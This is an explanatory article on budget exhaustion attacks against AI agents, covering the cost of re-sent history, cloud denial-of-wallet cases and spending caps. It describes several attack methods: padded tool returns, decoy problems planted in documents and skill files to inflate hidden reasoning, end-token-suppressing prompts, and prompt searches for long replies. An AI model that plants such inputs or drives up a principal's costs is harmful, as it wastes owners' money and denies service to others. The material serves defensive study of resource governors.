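# Budget exhaustion attacks on AI agents and the design of resource governors

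## How an AI agent spends money and how it can be made to overspend

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends. Each repetition uses services billed by the unit, and nothing in the cycle ties spending to the value of the task. In a budget exhaustion attack, an attacker gets an agent to keep consuming paid resources until its owner's money or quota runs out. Faulty software and ordinary mistakes can cause the same overspending without an attacker.

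*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a document archive for a security-breach report. The archive's search service returns results one page at a time. The user types a single sentence. The host, the software that runs the agent, adds standing instructions and a description of the search tool to it, then sends the whole text to a model. The model replies with a request for page 1. The host runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The model then replies with a request for page 2.

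This cycle is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

A tool return is the text that a tool sends back. The context is all the text in one request to the model, including earlier messages and tool returns. Providers measure text in tokens and charge for both the tokens that go into each call and the tokens that come out. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. A run is everything that happens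 for one task, including retries and the work of sub-agents.

### The cost of re-sending history

A model does not itself retain a conversation between calls, so either the host resends the earlier text or the provider stores it and feeds it back in. Zhang and colleagues point out that in both cases an old tool return can become billable input repeatedly.

Suppose the archive agent starts with a prompt of P tokens and each page of results adds T tokens. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth sends P + (N − 1)T. Over N calls the starting prompt goes out N times. The pages go out 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times, which adds up to N(N − 1)/2. Total input is therefore:

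N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With P = 2,000 and T = 5,000, a run of 30 calls uses 2.235 million input tokens, and a run of 60 calls uses 8.97 million, four times as many. These are modest assumptions, since 5,000 tokens is two average web pages. The formula also leaves out the model's own replies, which are added to the history.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the first call of the archive run costs 1.6 cents and the sixtieth costs $2.38. Because calls can differ this much in size, limiting their number is a poor way to limit spending.

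Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and charges less for that part when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. On Fable 5.2, tokens read from the cache cost $0.20 per million, one-fortieth of the normal price. The table applies these prices to the archive run. The last column assumes that every cache lookup succeeds and that adding text to the cache costs a quarter more than the normal price, Anthropic's usual surcharge.

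| Calls | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.235 million | $17.88 | $1.89 |
| 60 | 8.97 million | $71.76 | $4.70 |
| 200 | 99.9 million | $799.20 | $29.75 |

Caching cuts the bill by roughly nine-tenths or more, but part of the cost still grows quadratically with the number of calls. Going from 30 to 60 calls raises the charge for cache reads alone from $0.42 to $1.73, again about fourfold. This growth has little effect on the total in short runs, because most of the money goes on writing each new page to the cache once. After about 100 calls, the repeated reads make up the larger part of the bill. Cache hits make the provider's computation grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically, as Bolin notes, but the customer still pays for every cached token on every call.

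An agent can also lose the discount. The text must match exactly from the first token onwards, so in Codex, changing the list of tools or switching models mid-conversation can cause a cache miss. Anthropic's standard cache entry lasts five minutes. By the 200th call, the archive run has nearly filled a context window (the most text a model can handle in one call) of one million tokens. A single cache miss at that point would cost about $10, compared with about 25 cents for a hit. Hosts can interrupt the growth by replacing the history with a summary, but this may lose something the task needs.

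Zhang and colleagues checked the re-billing directly in an experiment of eight sessions, in which an agent using GPT-5.5 retrieved three pages of documents. When they added about 400 tokens of filler to the first page only, the three later calls carried 404, 407 and 404 extra input tokens. When they added it to every page, the extra input rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. These increases match what re-billing predicts, but the sample is very small, and the researchers discarded the token counts of two sessions as unreliable.

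Splitting a job among sub-agents saves money only when each gets a smaller part of it. In its description of TokenOps, a cost-control system for agents, Microsoft calculates the number of calls in a run as loop depth (how many steps follow one another) times fan-out (how many sub-agents work in parallel). If four sub-agents with separate histories each read 15 pages of the archive, they use 2.22 million input tokens in total, a quarter of what one agent uses to read all 60. If each of the four instead reads all 60 pages, the total is 35.9 million.

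### What can run out

Tokens are the most familiar thing an agent uses up, but there are several others:

- Model tokens. Output costs more than input, five times as much on current Claude models. In long runs the input usually dominates the bill anyway.
- Calls to tools and paid APIs (services that other software can call for a fee). Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the search results then count as input tokens in later calls.
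- Computing time. Anthropic bills $0.08 for each hour that one of its hosted agent sessions is running, and $0.05 per hour for a code-execution container once a monthly free allowance is gone.
- Rented machines. An agent with access to a cloud account can start servers that go on costing money after the run has ended.
- Rate limits, which are ceilings on how much an account may use in a given period. A runaway agent can use up the allowance and leave other users of the same account with refused requests.
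- Money the agent may spend itself, from a prepaid balance or a payment card. Here the loss has no connection with the amount of computing. One cheap call can place an expensive order.

These resources tend to run out together. Eilon Cohen, quoted by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, warned that a single user request can become hundreds of operations behind the scenes. Those operations can exhaust the budget, drain quotas with outside services and slow service for everyone else.

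### Denial of service and denial of wallet

The aim of a denial-of-service attack is to make a system unavailable, usually by overloading it. The aim of a denial-of-wallet attack, a term from pay-per-use cloud computing, is to make the victim pay for useless computation. The service may keep working normally, which makes the attack harder to notice because nobody complains about an outage. But the two kinds of attack overlap. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the victim has set a budget, the attack exhausts it and the task stops, which also denies service. If there is no budget, the cost keeps growing.

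Researchers often express the damage as an amplification factor, which is consumption under attack divided by a baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Zhang and colleagues divide a session's total input by the input of its first call, and report a maximum of 14,293 across their tests. The harmless 30-call archive run scores about 1,100 by the same measure because it is long.

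The standard industry category for this is "unbounded consumption", an entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists security risks in software built on large language models. OWASP (2026), the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, updated the list in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the current definition covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of the model, so that attackers can disrupt the service, inflict unsustainable costs or copy the model.

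The category rose from tenth place to sixth in the new edition. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one-quarter, so the ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. The change in emphasis is probably more informative than the change in rank. The previous entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, described denial of wallet as attackers setting off a large number of operations. The 2026 text, as Invicti quotes it, focuses on attackers triggering very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. That fits agents better, since one request may be enough. Invicti also notes that counting requests is no longer sufficient and that the new entry recommends spending caps and controls that count tokens.

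### Hostile input, faulty code and honest error

OWASP's definition involves an attacker, but a host has to deal with overspending from three sources, only one of which is malicious.

Hostile input is any text an attacker gets to the model through a user's message, a web page, a document or a tool return. In the case Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker controls only what an already approved tool returns, with no password for the victim's model account and no code running on the victim's machine. The attacker can increase T in the formula by padding results, or N by giving the model reasons to fetch another page. They can also prompt the model to write long answers, which raises the output bill. Each return can look like a plausible step in the user's task, so a filter that looks for stolen data or a changed goal may miss the attack.

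An agent can overspend because of faulty code in the host or in the application around it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Its worked example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. The program kept calling a model for as long as the model's reply contained a request for a tool. After each web-search request, it added two more messages to the history and sent the enlarged history back. Only the model's output could end the loop, because the code had no maximum number of calls and no time limit. Such a loop can work normally for months and then fail to stop on one unusual input. An attacker who finds the loop can also trigger it deliberately, so faulty code and hostile input overlap as sources of overspending.

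An agent can overspend through honest error, when nobody is attacking and the code works as designed. A search gives a weak result, the agent tries again, and after a few hundred calls the run has cost more than the task was worth. Microsoft notes that no single call looks wrong. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much spending varies by running eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30. The expensive runs were not noticeably more successful, and the agents in them repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

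Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. They suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may waste less.

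Users also contribute to the waste. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full task specification down to a plain description raised token spending by 29.7%. An operator cannot tell from the bill alone which of the three sources is responsible. A large bill is also not proof that anything is wrong, because some tasks are long.

### Resource governors

A resource governor is the part of the host, or of the infrastructure under it, that meters consumption and can refuse or stop work. Its two basic kinds of limit are a soft limit, at which it issues a warning but lets work continue, and a hard cap, at which it refuses further work.

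If the archive run is repeated without caching, under a soft limit of $5 and a hard cap of $10 for input, the total input cost passes $5 on the 16th call. The governor blocks the 23rd call because it would take the total past $10. The first $5 covers about 16 calls but the second covers only six, so a person has little time to read the warning and decide what to do.

A monthly account budget is usually too slow to stop a run from overspending. Microsoft argues that the total such a budget acts on is known only after the run has finished, and doesn't show which run was responsible. A governor has to count spending during the run and match each call to its run.

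The decision should also be kept away from the model because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the model chooses its next tool from the state of the task, and only the host has the running total of spending unless it shares it. Asking the model for an estimate in advance does not help much either. Bai and colleagues had models predict their token use before starting, and every model guessed too low, with correlations between predicted and actual use no higher than 0.39. TokenOps therefore uses fixed rules in ordinary code. Before each call, it compares the run's spending with the budget, then allows the call, makes it smaller, sends it to a cheaper model or refuses it.

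A governor can also cause a false interruption, in which a limit stops a legitimate run that would have finished. The archive agent, for example, might have found its report on page 23. The owner has then paid for most of the work and gets no result. For this reason, Microsoft treats a halt as the last resort and first tries to make the remaining calls cheaper.

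## Runaway cloud bills and the move from alerts to hard caps

Well before AI agents existed, cloud customers faced a tradeoff between an open-ended bill and a service that stops at a limit. For years the largest providers gave them little choice. They sent an email when spending passed a threshold and kept charging. In 2026 Google Cloud and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) began offering limits that stop the spending, and OpenAI reintroduced its own.

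### From economic denial of sustainability to denial of wallet

In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security architect, described an attack he called economic denial of sustainability. Cloud customers pay for whatever their services use, so an attacker can send requests that look like ordinary visits and push the bill up until the business can't afford to run. Cohen (2009) brought the idea to a cloud computing discussion group in *Cloud Attack*, and several members replied that it was an old problem. One remembered hackers taking revenge on companies with bad customer support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines.

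Another member compared it with click fraud, in which someone clicks on online adverts to run up the advertiser's costs. Unlike Amazon with its cloud, the search companies had accepted responsibility for fighting the fraud, and an advertiser could lose only what it had paid in advance. Hoff replied that it didn't matter how old the problem was, because most businesses lacked the resources of Yahoo or eBay to detect such traffic and expected their provider to do it.

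The discussion also contains an early hint that attackers were not the main cause of surprise bills. According to one member, Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, said in a speech that when customers launched large numbers of machines, the cause was usually a software error.

*Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin* (Idziorek and Tannian, 2011) studied the attack under the name fraudulent resource consumption. A dissertation with the same title (Idziorek, 2012) points out that cloud contracts make customers pay for all use of their rented systems, whether or not it was in good faith. The attacker uses a little extra over a long period, so defences that look for a sudden surge miss it. Idziorek proposed three measurements for telling such traffic from real visits. In experiments, attackers who had not seen a site's own logs had difficulty imitating normal browsing. That is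 encouraging for websites with human visitors, but probably less so for a paid API, where the legitimate customers are also programs.

The current name, "denial of wallet", comes from serverless computing, in which a customer uploads a small piece of code, called a function, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives and charges for the running time. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as deliberately calling such functions repeatedly and in large numbers until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. Others had already used the name, along with "denial of capital" and "financial exhaustion attack". The 2021 definition covers only deliberate attacks on serverless functions, but security writers now apply the term to other services that charge by use, including language models.

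In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no public case of a denial-of-wallet attack. For *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025), Dorsett, Mann and colleagues found only ten studies that met their criteria, and very little data on real losses. They suspect that many victims never recognize the attack, since slow, steady abuse looks like ordinary traffic. Most of the academic figures therefore come from simulations.

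### How automatic scaling turns an outage into a bill

Suppose a company rents one server that can answer 100 requests a second, and an attacker sends it 1,000. Most requests fail, including those of real customers, but the rent stays the same. If the company uses automatic scaling, which starts more servers when demand rises, ten servers answer every request and customers notice nothing, but the company pays for all ten. *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015) describes this shift from running out of capacity to losing money as the basic change that the cloud made to denial-of-service attacks.

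Serverless platforms are designed to scale this way. Kelly and colleagues built a private test platform and attacked one function from a single machine with a standard flooding tool. The machine triggered over 130,000 calls in an hour, and the platform kept starting new copies of the function to handle them.

A limit on requests from any one address stops that attack, so they also calculated the cost of a slow one spread across many computers. Their example was a function that shrinks a phone photo in about three seconds. If 1,000 hijacked computers each called it 2,000 times an hour, or once every 1.8 seconds, the owner would owe roughly $40,000 after a month. That is about 1.5 billion calls at less than three-thousandths of a cent each.

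The sender of a request also affects how much it costs. When Kelly and colleagues increased the width of the test images from 540 to 8,640 pixels, the running time rose about 41-fold, from 0.24 to 9.9 seconds. A limit on the number of requests would not have accounted for this difference, just as a limit on an agent's model calls does not account for how much text each call contains.

Limits on running time and request rates reduce the possible bill, but Kelly and colleagues note that these limits, like a budget on an agent, let an attacker cause an outage instead.

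Automatic scaling also magnifies ordinary mistakes. The photo function in the test ran whenever someone uploaded an image to a storage folder, and it saved the small version in a separate folder. If a programmer had it save to the original folder instead, each small image would count as a new upload and start the function again, without end. To catch such loops, Lambda, AWS's serverless service, now counts how often a function has run in a chain that began with one event, and by default it stops the chain after about 16 runs. It can follow the chain only through certain AWS services, so a loop that passes through other services can go undetected.

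### Four bills from the Gemini API

The best-documented recent cases involve the Gemini API, through which developers pay to use Google's models. In the first, around 23 August 2025, developers began seeing charges for images they had never asked Gemini to make. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, collected their accounts. One developer who had used the API only to translate product descriptions was billed more than $1,000. The developer deleted every API key (the secret code that identifies the account to charge), but another $200 in charges appeared within 20 minutes. Someone else reported charges of more than $70,000.

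Google blamed an incorrect pricing configuration and promised to refund everyone. Some developers got credit towards future Google Cloud use, which was little help to those who rarely used it. Others disputed the charges with their banks, and at least one said that Google responded by disabling payments across its services, including YouTube and the Play Store. A spending cap would have contained the damage, as PPC Land argues, but a cap based on the same wrong prices would also have stopped translation work that actually cost very little.

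In the second case, someone stole a Gemini API key from three developers in Mexico in February 2026 and used it to generate text and images. The firm normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, but the thief spent $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $180 every six minutes (Tom's Hardware, *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*). The developers asked Google to reduce the charge, but it had not offered to by early March (Tech Newsday, *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*, 2026).

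In the third case, no one had to break in to get the key, because website owners often put Google Maps keys in the public code of their pages. A relative of the owners of a small Brazilian tire shop described the case in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum. The shop's project had an unrestricted Maps key from 2021, and when Gemini was switched on in the project in December 2025, the key began to work for Gemini too. In June 2026 strangers used it for most of some 594,000 calls, at a cost of about $14,000. The security company Truffle Security had reported the flaw in February. According to the relative, Google first called this behaviour intended and later reclassified it as a bug. The charge went to the family's card, and they were still disputing it when the relative wrote.

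The fastest of the four took about 40 minutes. On 28 April 2026, someone spent around $6,000 using a Gemini API key from a small prototype that had been idle since November. The key was in code the site sent to visitors' browsers, according to the owner's account, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026). Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly after the spike, probably sooner than a person would have.

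Google confirmed the pricing error, but most other details of these cases come from the victims. Their accounts agree that a small customer's bill can grow quickly.

### Why alerts failed

An alert can save money only after the provider has added up the customer's usage and someone has read the message and acted. Charges accrue during both steps, so spending beyond the threshold is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the total delay.

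The first delay often lasts hours. Developers quoted by PPC Land said Google's dashboards took up to 48 hours to show accurate usage during the 2025 pricing error. The tire shop's charges took ten hours to appear. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a relative of the shop's owners complained that the delay made it harder to get help, because the first support agent a victim reaches cannot yet see what happened. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs normally take about a day to appear, and sometimes longer, because Google's billing systems are complex.

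The second delay depends on when the email arrives. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of a message sent at midnight on a Saturday that nobody reads until Monday. The thief in the Mexican case spent about $1,715 an hour on average. At that rate, a ten-hour wait for billing data costs $17,000, and the 33 hours from the end of Saturday to 9 a.m. on Monday cost another $57,000. Faster billing data would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

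Some customers also mistook an alert for a limit. In March 2020 the startup Milkie Way ran an internal test of Cloud Run, Google's service for running customers' code, with Google's Firebase database. The founder's account, *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, describes how the test nearly bankrupted the company. Milkie Way had set a $7 billing budget and chosen a free database plan, according to *Google Cloud (over)Run*. In another case, a student set a £5 alert before training a model on old chat messages. The job ran for about four hours overnight and cost £11,550. The student's account, *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, explains that Google's budget alerts did not stop the spending.

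Larger customers knew that alerts don't stop spending and built their own shut-offs. In *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, Google Cloud managers McMullin and Gupta (2026) acknowledged that traditional cost tools warn people without enforcing a budget. As a result, many companies had resorted to drastic measures such as disconnecting their payment method from their cloud account.

### The caps of 2026

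Google's first spending cap for Gemini arrived on 16 March 2026, in AI Studio, its website for developers. A version for the wider Google Cloud opened to the public as a preview on 28 July. It gets round slow billing data by not waiting for the actual bill. Suppose a team wants to spend no more than $100 a month on Gemini:

1. The team chooses one project and one service. Four services are eligible: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. A project that uses all four needs four caps.
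2. Google estimates the cost of usage as it happens, at list prices and without discounts or credits. A team with a 20% discount will reach its $100 cap when it really owes $80.
3. Google emails the team at $50, $80 and $100.
4. Once the estimate passes $100, Google blocks new requests to that service in that project. Requests already under way run to completion, and the team pays for them. Other services carry on as normal, as do fixed charges such as storage.
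5. The block takes some time to come into force. The team pays for anything it uses in the meantime, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit.
6. The cap resets on the first of the next month. The team can lift it sooner, though the service may then need up to an hour to recover fully.

If a team lifts a cap by hand, the cap will not trigger again that month unless the team also raises the amount. Google does not allow changes to a cap while it is blocking requests, so the team has to lift it first and raise the amount afterwards. The second step is easy to miss when a live service has stopped and someone wants to restore it immediately. If a faulty program caused the spending, missing that step lets it continue without limit.

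How much a customer can lose beyond the cap depends on how long the cap takes to take effect. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google put the delay for the AI Studio version at about ten minutes. The thief in the Mexican case would have spent less than $300 in that time, but whoever used the prototype's key in April was spending $150 a minute and could have added $1,500. Requests already under way add to the loss, especially for agents. If an agent has 50 sub-agents, each waiting for a reply when the block begins, the owner pays for 50 more model calls.

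AWS began releasing its own project-wide spend limits to some customers in September 2026. When spending reaches the limit, AWS stops everything in the project until the owner raises the limit. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS says this minimum keeps normal variation in spending from triggering a disruptive shutdown.

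Customers can also choose earlier interventions based on a forecast. About seven days before a project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from starting. At five days it pauses idle resources, and at four days it pauses the active ones that cost the most. Pausing some resources means deleting them. AWS terminates a rented server after saving a copy of its disks, and it deletes reserved capacity on Bedrock, its AI model service, together with any custom model the customer had trained for it. Forecasts suit spending that climbs over weeks, but they probably wouldn't have helped with the 40-minute spike in April.

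When a spending cap takes effect late, Google charges the customer for the excess, while AWS appears to absorb it. AWS describes its limit as the most a customer will pay in a month, and its instructions for restarting a paused project mention usage "that was not charged".

OpenAI had a hard cap in 2024, when it introduced separate projects within an account. In *OpenAI*, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the setting, which rejected API requests above a monthly amount. Customers later found that it no longer worked. One set a $1 budget on a test project, exceeded it and received only an email. In *Project limits not being respected*, this customer reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed the change and admitted that the documentation was wrong. Users disagree about when the caps stopped working. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one says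 that they had not worked for about a year, and another that they had worked until five days earlier. A forum member guessed that delays in the usage data had made a hard limit impractical.

The evidence that OpenAI removed hard spend limits comes from customers, but OpenAI's own *Changelog* records their return, listing them as a new feature on 22 July 2026. A customer can set them for one project or for the whole organization. Once recorded spending reaches the limit, OpenAI refuses further requests with error 429, though its *Spend limits* warns that a small amount of extra usage can get through first. Many programs respond to error 429 by slowing down and trying again, which is right for a rate limit but useless against a monthly cap. The host has to read the more detailed code that comes with the error to tell which limit it has hit.

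### Whether caps should be on by default

All these controls protect only customers who turn them on. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that services that charge by use should have a hard cap by default. Coding agents make it very easy to create software that spends money, even for people who have never run a cloud service. Customers who want no cap could tick a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges. Willison adds that agents could help by recommending providers that have caps.

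The usual objection to hard caps is that businesses do not want a live service to fail because someone set a budget too low. Willison expects most of them to prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. That is plausible for a small firm, but a large shop could lose more than $10,000 in sales during an hour offline. A sudden success also looks much like an attack in the billing data. Willison liked OpenAI's original cap because people could safely publish an experiment that might go viral, but a company that has just launched a product would want its service to keep running if demand surged.

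The cases above mostly favour Willison. An idle prototype, a tire shop and a student's weekend project had little to lose from an interruption, and their owners were not the sort to study billing controls. Even a generous default cap would have helped. If Google had capped the Mexican firm at ten times its normal monthly spending, the thief would have reached the limit in just over an hour. An unnecessary shutdown is also easier to put right than a runaway bill, because the owner usually notices quickly and can lift the cap. Without a cap, the owner may not learn of the problem until the money is gone.

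Providers already impose some limits. Google caps monthly spending for each level of Gemini customer, and OpenAI assigns every organization a monthly usage limit. But these limits rise as a customer moves up the levels, and the provider sets them without knowing what a particular project is worth to its owner.

Heaton sorts services by whether an outage or a runaway bill would be worse. Test systems and internal tools should stop at a cap, while a shop on its busiest day should stay up and send an alert to someone able to act. This works only if the two kinds of service have separate budgets, so Heaton recommends giving each automated tool its own key and limit, and keeping experiments in a separate project.

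## Inputs that make a single model call expensive

A single model call can be expensive because nobody knows in advance how much the model will write. A language model produces its reply one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for these tokens as output, often without showing them to the customer.

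How much a model reasons depends on the input. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary questions. Short factual questions took 1,158 output tokens on average, and competition maths problems took 11,926. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, those outputs would cost about 5 cents and 48 cents, although either kind of question fits in a paragraph.

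A problem that is easy for people can take more tokens than a hard one. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found that three early reasoning models used about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku but only 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because each failed check sends them back to try again. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a question as trivial as 2 + 3.

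### Sponge examples and answers that do not end

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. To attack language systems, they used unfamiliar strings, which the software split into far more tokens than ordinary words. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. As a simple defence, they proposed measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use, setting a threshold and returning an error when an input exceeds it.

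Sponge examples work less well on current language models, so later researchers tried to make the output longer instead. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets the end token, which the model produces to finish its reply. The attacker has a full copy of the model, so they can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance that the model will stop. They adjust the prompt until that chance is close to zero throughout the reply. The finished prompt is a short string of nonsense.

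Dong and colleagues compared attack prompts with ordinary prompts on 13 open models. For a chat model called Samantha, the attack raised the average output length from 314 tokens to 3,952, just short of the 4,096-token limit. The attack was weaker when the model chose its words more randomly. With a 1,024-token limit, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced Samantha's average output from 944 tokens to 406.

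Engorgio is probably a small threat to customers of closed commercial models. When Liu and colleagues tried Engorgio-style prompts on their ten newer models, the average reply was between 282 and 731 tokens, shorter than the reply to a factual question. The newer models may still be vulnerable, because Liu and colleagues did not use the models' internals to build the prompts. A company that runs an open model on its own servers is more exposed, since an attacker can download the same model.

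A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Dong and colleagues calculated that a filter strict enough to catch the nonsensical Engorgio prompts would also block 4.3% to 18.6% of legitimate queries, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues' input detector caught every Engorgio prompt and raised no false alarms on factual questions or maths problems. Part of the difference probably comes from the test questions. Dong and colleagues had translated theirs into nine other languages, so their result is the better guide for a service with customers around the world.

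### Decoy problems in retrieved documents

In an OverThink attack, the attacker plants a decoy in a web page, document or code file that they control and the agent will read. The decoy is a long problem with a plausible reason for solving it. When a user asks the agent something unrelated, the model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and still answers the user's question. The answer is correct but takes longer, and the main sign of the attack is a high token count.

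Kumar and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Their baseline was the same question with a clean document. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions paired with Wikipedia articles, the attack raised o1's reasoning tokens 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150. On SQuAD, which uses short passages, it raised them 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440. The ratios differ because the clean baselines differ, so the absolute increase is more useful for setting a budget. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens per question, or about 28 cents at Fable 5.2's price.

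Answers mostly stayed correct, and no model lost more than four percentage points of accuracy on FreshQA. On a harder test with murder mysteries, Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% while Gemini 2.5 rose from 58% to 66%, which suggests a lot of noise. A decoy written to fit a particular document used up more reasoning tokens than a general one, raising GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA from about 600 tokens to 15,500.

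The researchers also attacked coding agents by planting decoys in skill files, which hold instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold in Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8-fold in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Kimi K2.6. All three still passed every test of the finished software. In Claude Code, reasoning grew by only about 400 tokens, but other output grew by about 8,000 because the agent wrote extra files to solve the decoy. A governor that counted only reasoning tokens would miss most of that increase.

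Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But they do not compare this with Fable 5's reasoning on clean documents, so the model may reason longer about everything. They do include a clean baseline for Sonnet 5, in a small test that added distracting details to images, and reasoning rose by only 50%.

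### Attacks through the ordinary interface

An attacker can send expensive prompts directly, as an ordinary customer. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can only submit text and count the tokens that come back. Their program tries many short prompts, keeps the ones that get the longest replies and searches for better versions of them. It got replies of more than 4,000 tokens from all eight models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. By their estimate, the search cost no more than 44 cents per model.

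These results are hard to turn into an amplification factor because Li and colleagues cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens and compared ThinkTrap with other attacks, not with ordinary questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary maths problem took nearly three times that many tokens, so a reply of 4,096 tokens is not unusual for a reasoning model. The prompts also worked poorly on unrelated models, most of which replied with fewer than 800 tokens, so an attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each new target.

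This kind of search also slows as it succeeds, because the attacker has to wait for longer and longer replies. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which evolves prompts in a similar way, lists the cost of these trial queries as a limitation. Liu and colleagues avoided the wait by training a small network to predict how long an open model would reason about a prompt. They used its predictions to train another model to write short puzzles in natural language, then sent the puzzles to other models through the normal interface. The table shows the average number of output tokens for three commercial models.

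| Input | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
| Competition maths | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| ReasoningBomb puzzles | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 |

Across all ten models, the puzzles averaged 181 tokens and the replies 18,759. The amplification factor is therefore 104 relative to the prompt, 16 relative to the reply to a factual question, and only 1.6 relative to the reply to a maths problem. The last figure is the most worrying for a defender, because an attacker looks much like a customer asking a difficult maths question. When Liu and colleagues checked both the puzzles and the replies of one open model, Qwen3-32B, their detectors flagged just 1.6% of the attacks.

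### What a maximum output length does

A host can set a maximum output length of M tokens for each call, and the provider stops the reply there even if it is unfinished. With M at 32,000 and a price of $40 per million output tokens, no reply can cost more than $1.28. A known maximum also lets a governor set aside enough money before the call.

The limit of M output tokens applies to each call separately, so n calls can produce n·M tokens. A run of 200 calls could produce 6.4 million tokens and cost $256, excluding input. If the host retries a call that hit the limit, it pays for the output again. An attacker who can trigger more calls, for example through a tool's replies, can add up to M output tokens with each one.

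A token limit high enough for difficult work also lets hostile requests use a lot of computing time. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a limit of 32,000 tokens in which one request in ten was hostile. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of legitimate requests the service could handle.

Lowering M reduces the damage but also cuts off legitimate work. A limit of 8,000 tokens would shorten Claude 4.5's average reply to a ReasoningBomb puzzle by about two-thirds, but it would also cut off a maths reply of average length, which was 9,591 tokens. If the limit falls in the middle of the reasoning, the customer may pay for thousands of tokens and receive an empty answer. A host can reduce this problem by setting M separately for each kind of call, since an agent needs far fewer tokens to choose the next page of search results than to write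 a program.

A server's owner needs a tighter limit on reply length than a customer who pays by the token. Li and colleagues ran a small model on four older gaming graphics cards and sent it ten attack prompts a minute. The service stayed stable with a limit of 128 tokens, but it slowed noticeably at 256, and at 1,024 it did about as badly as with no limit. A customer paying $40 per million tokens, however, would owe at most about 4 cents for a 1,024-token reply. The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware, and a larger system could probably handle longer replies.

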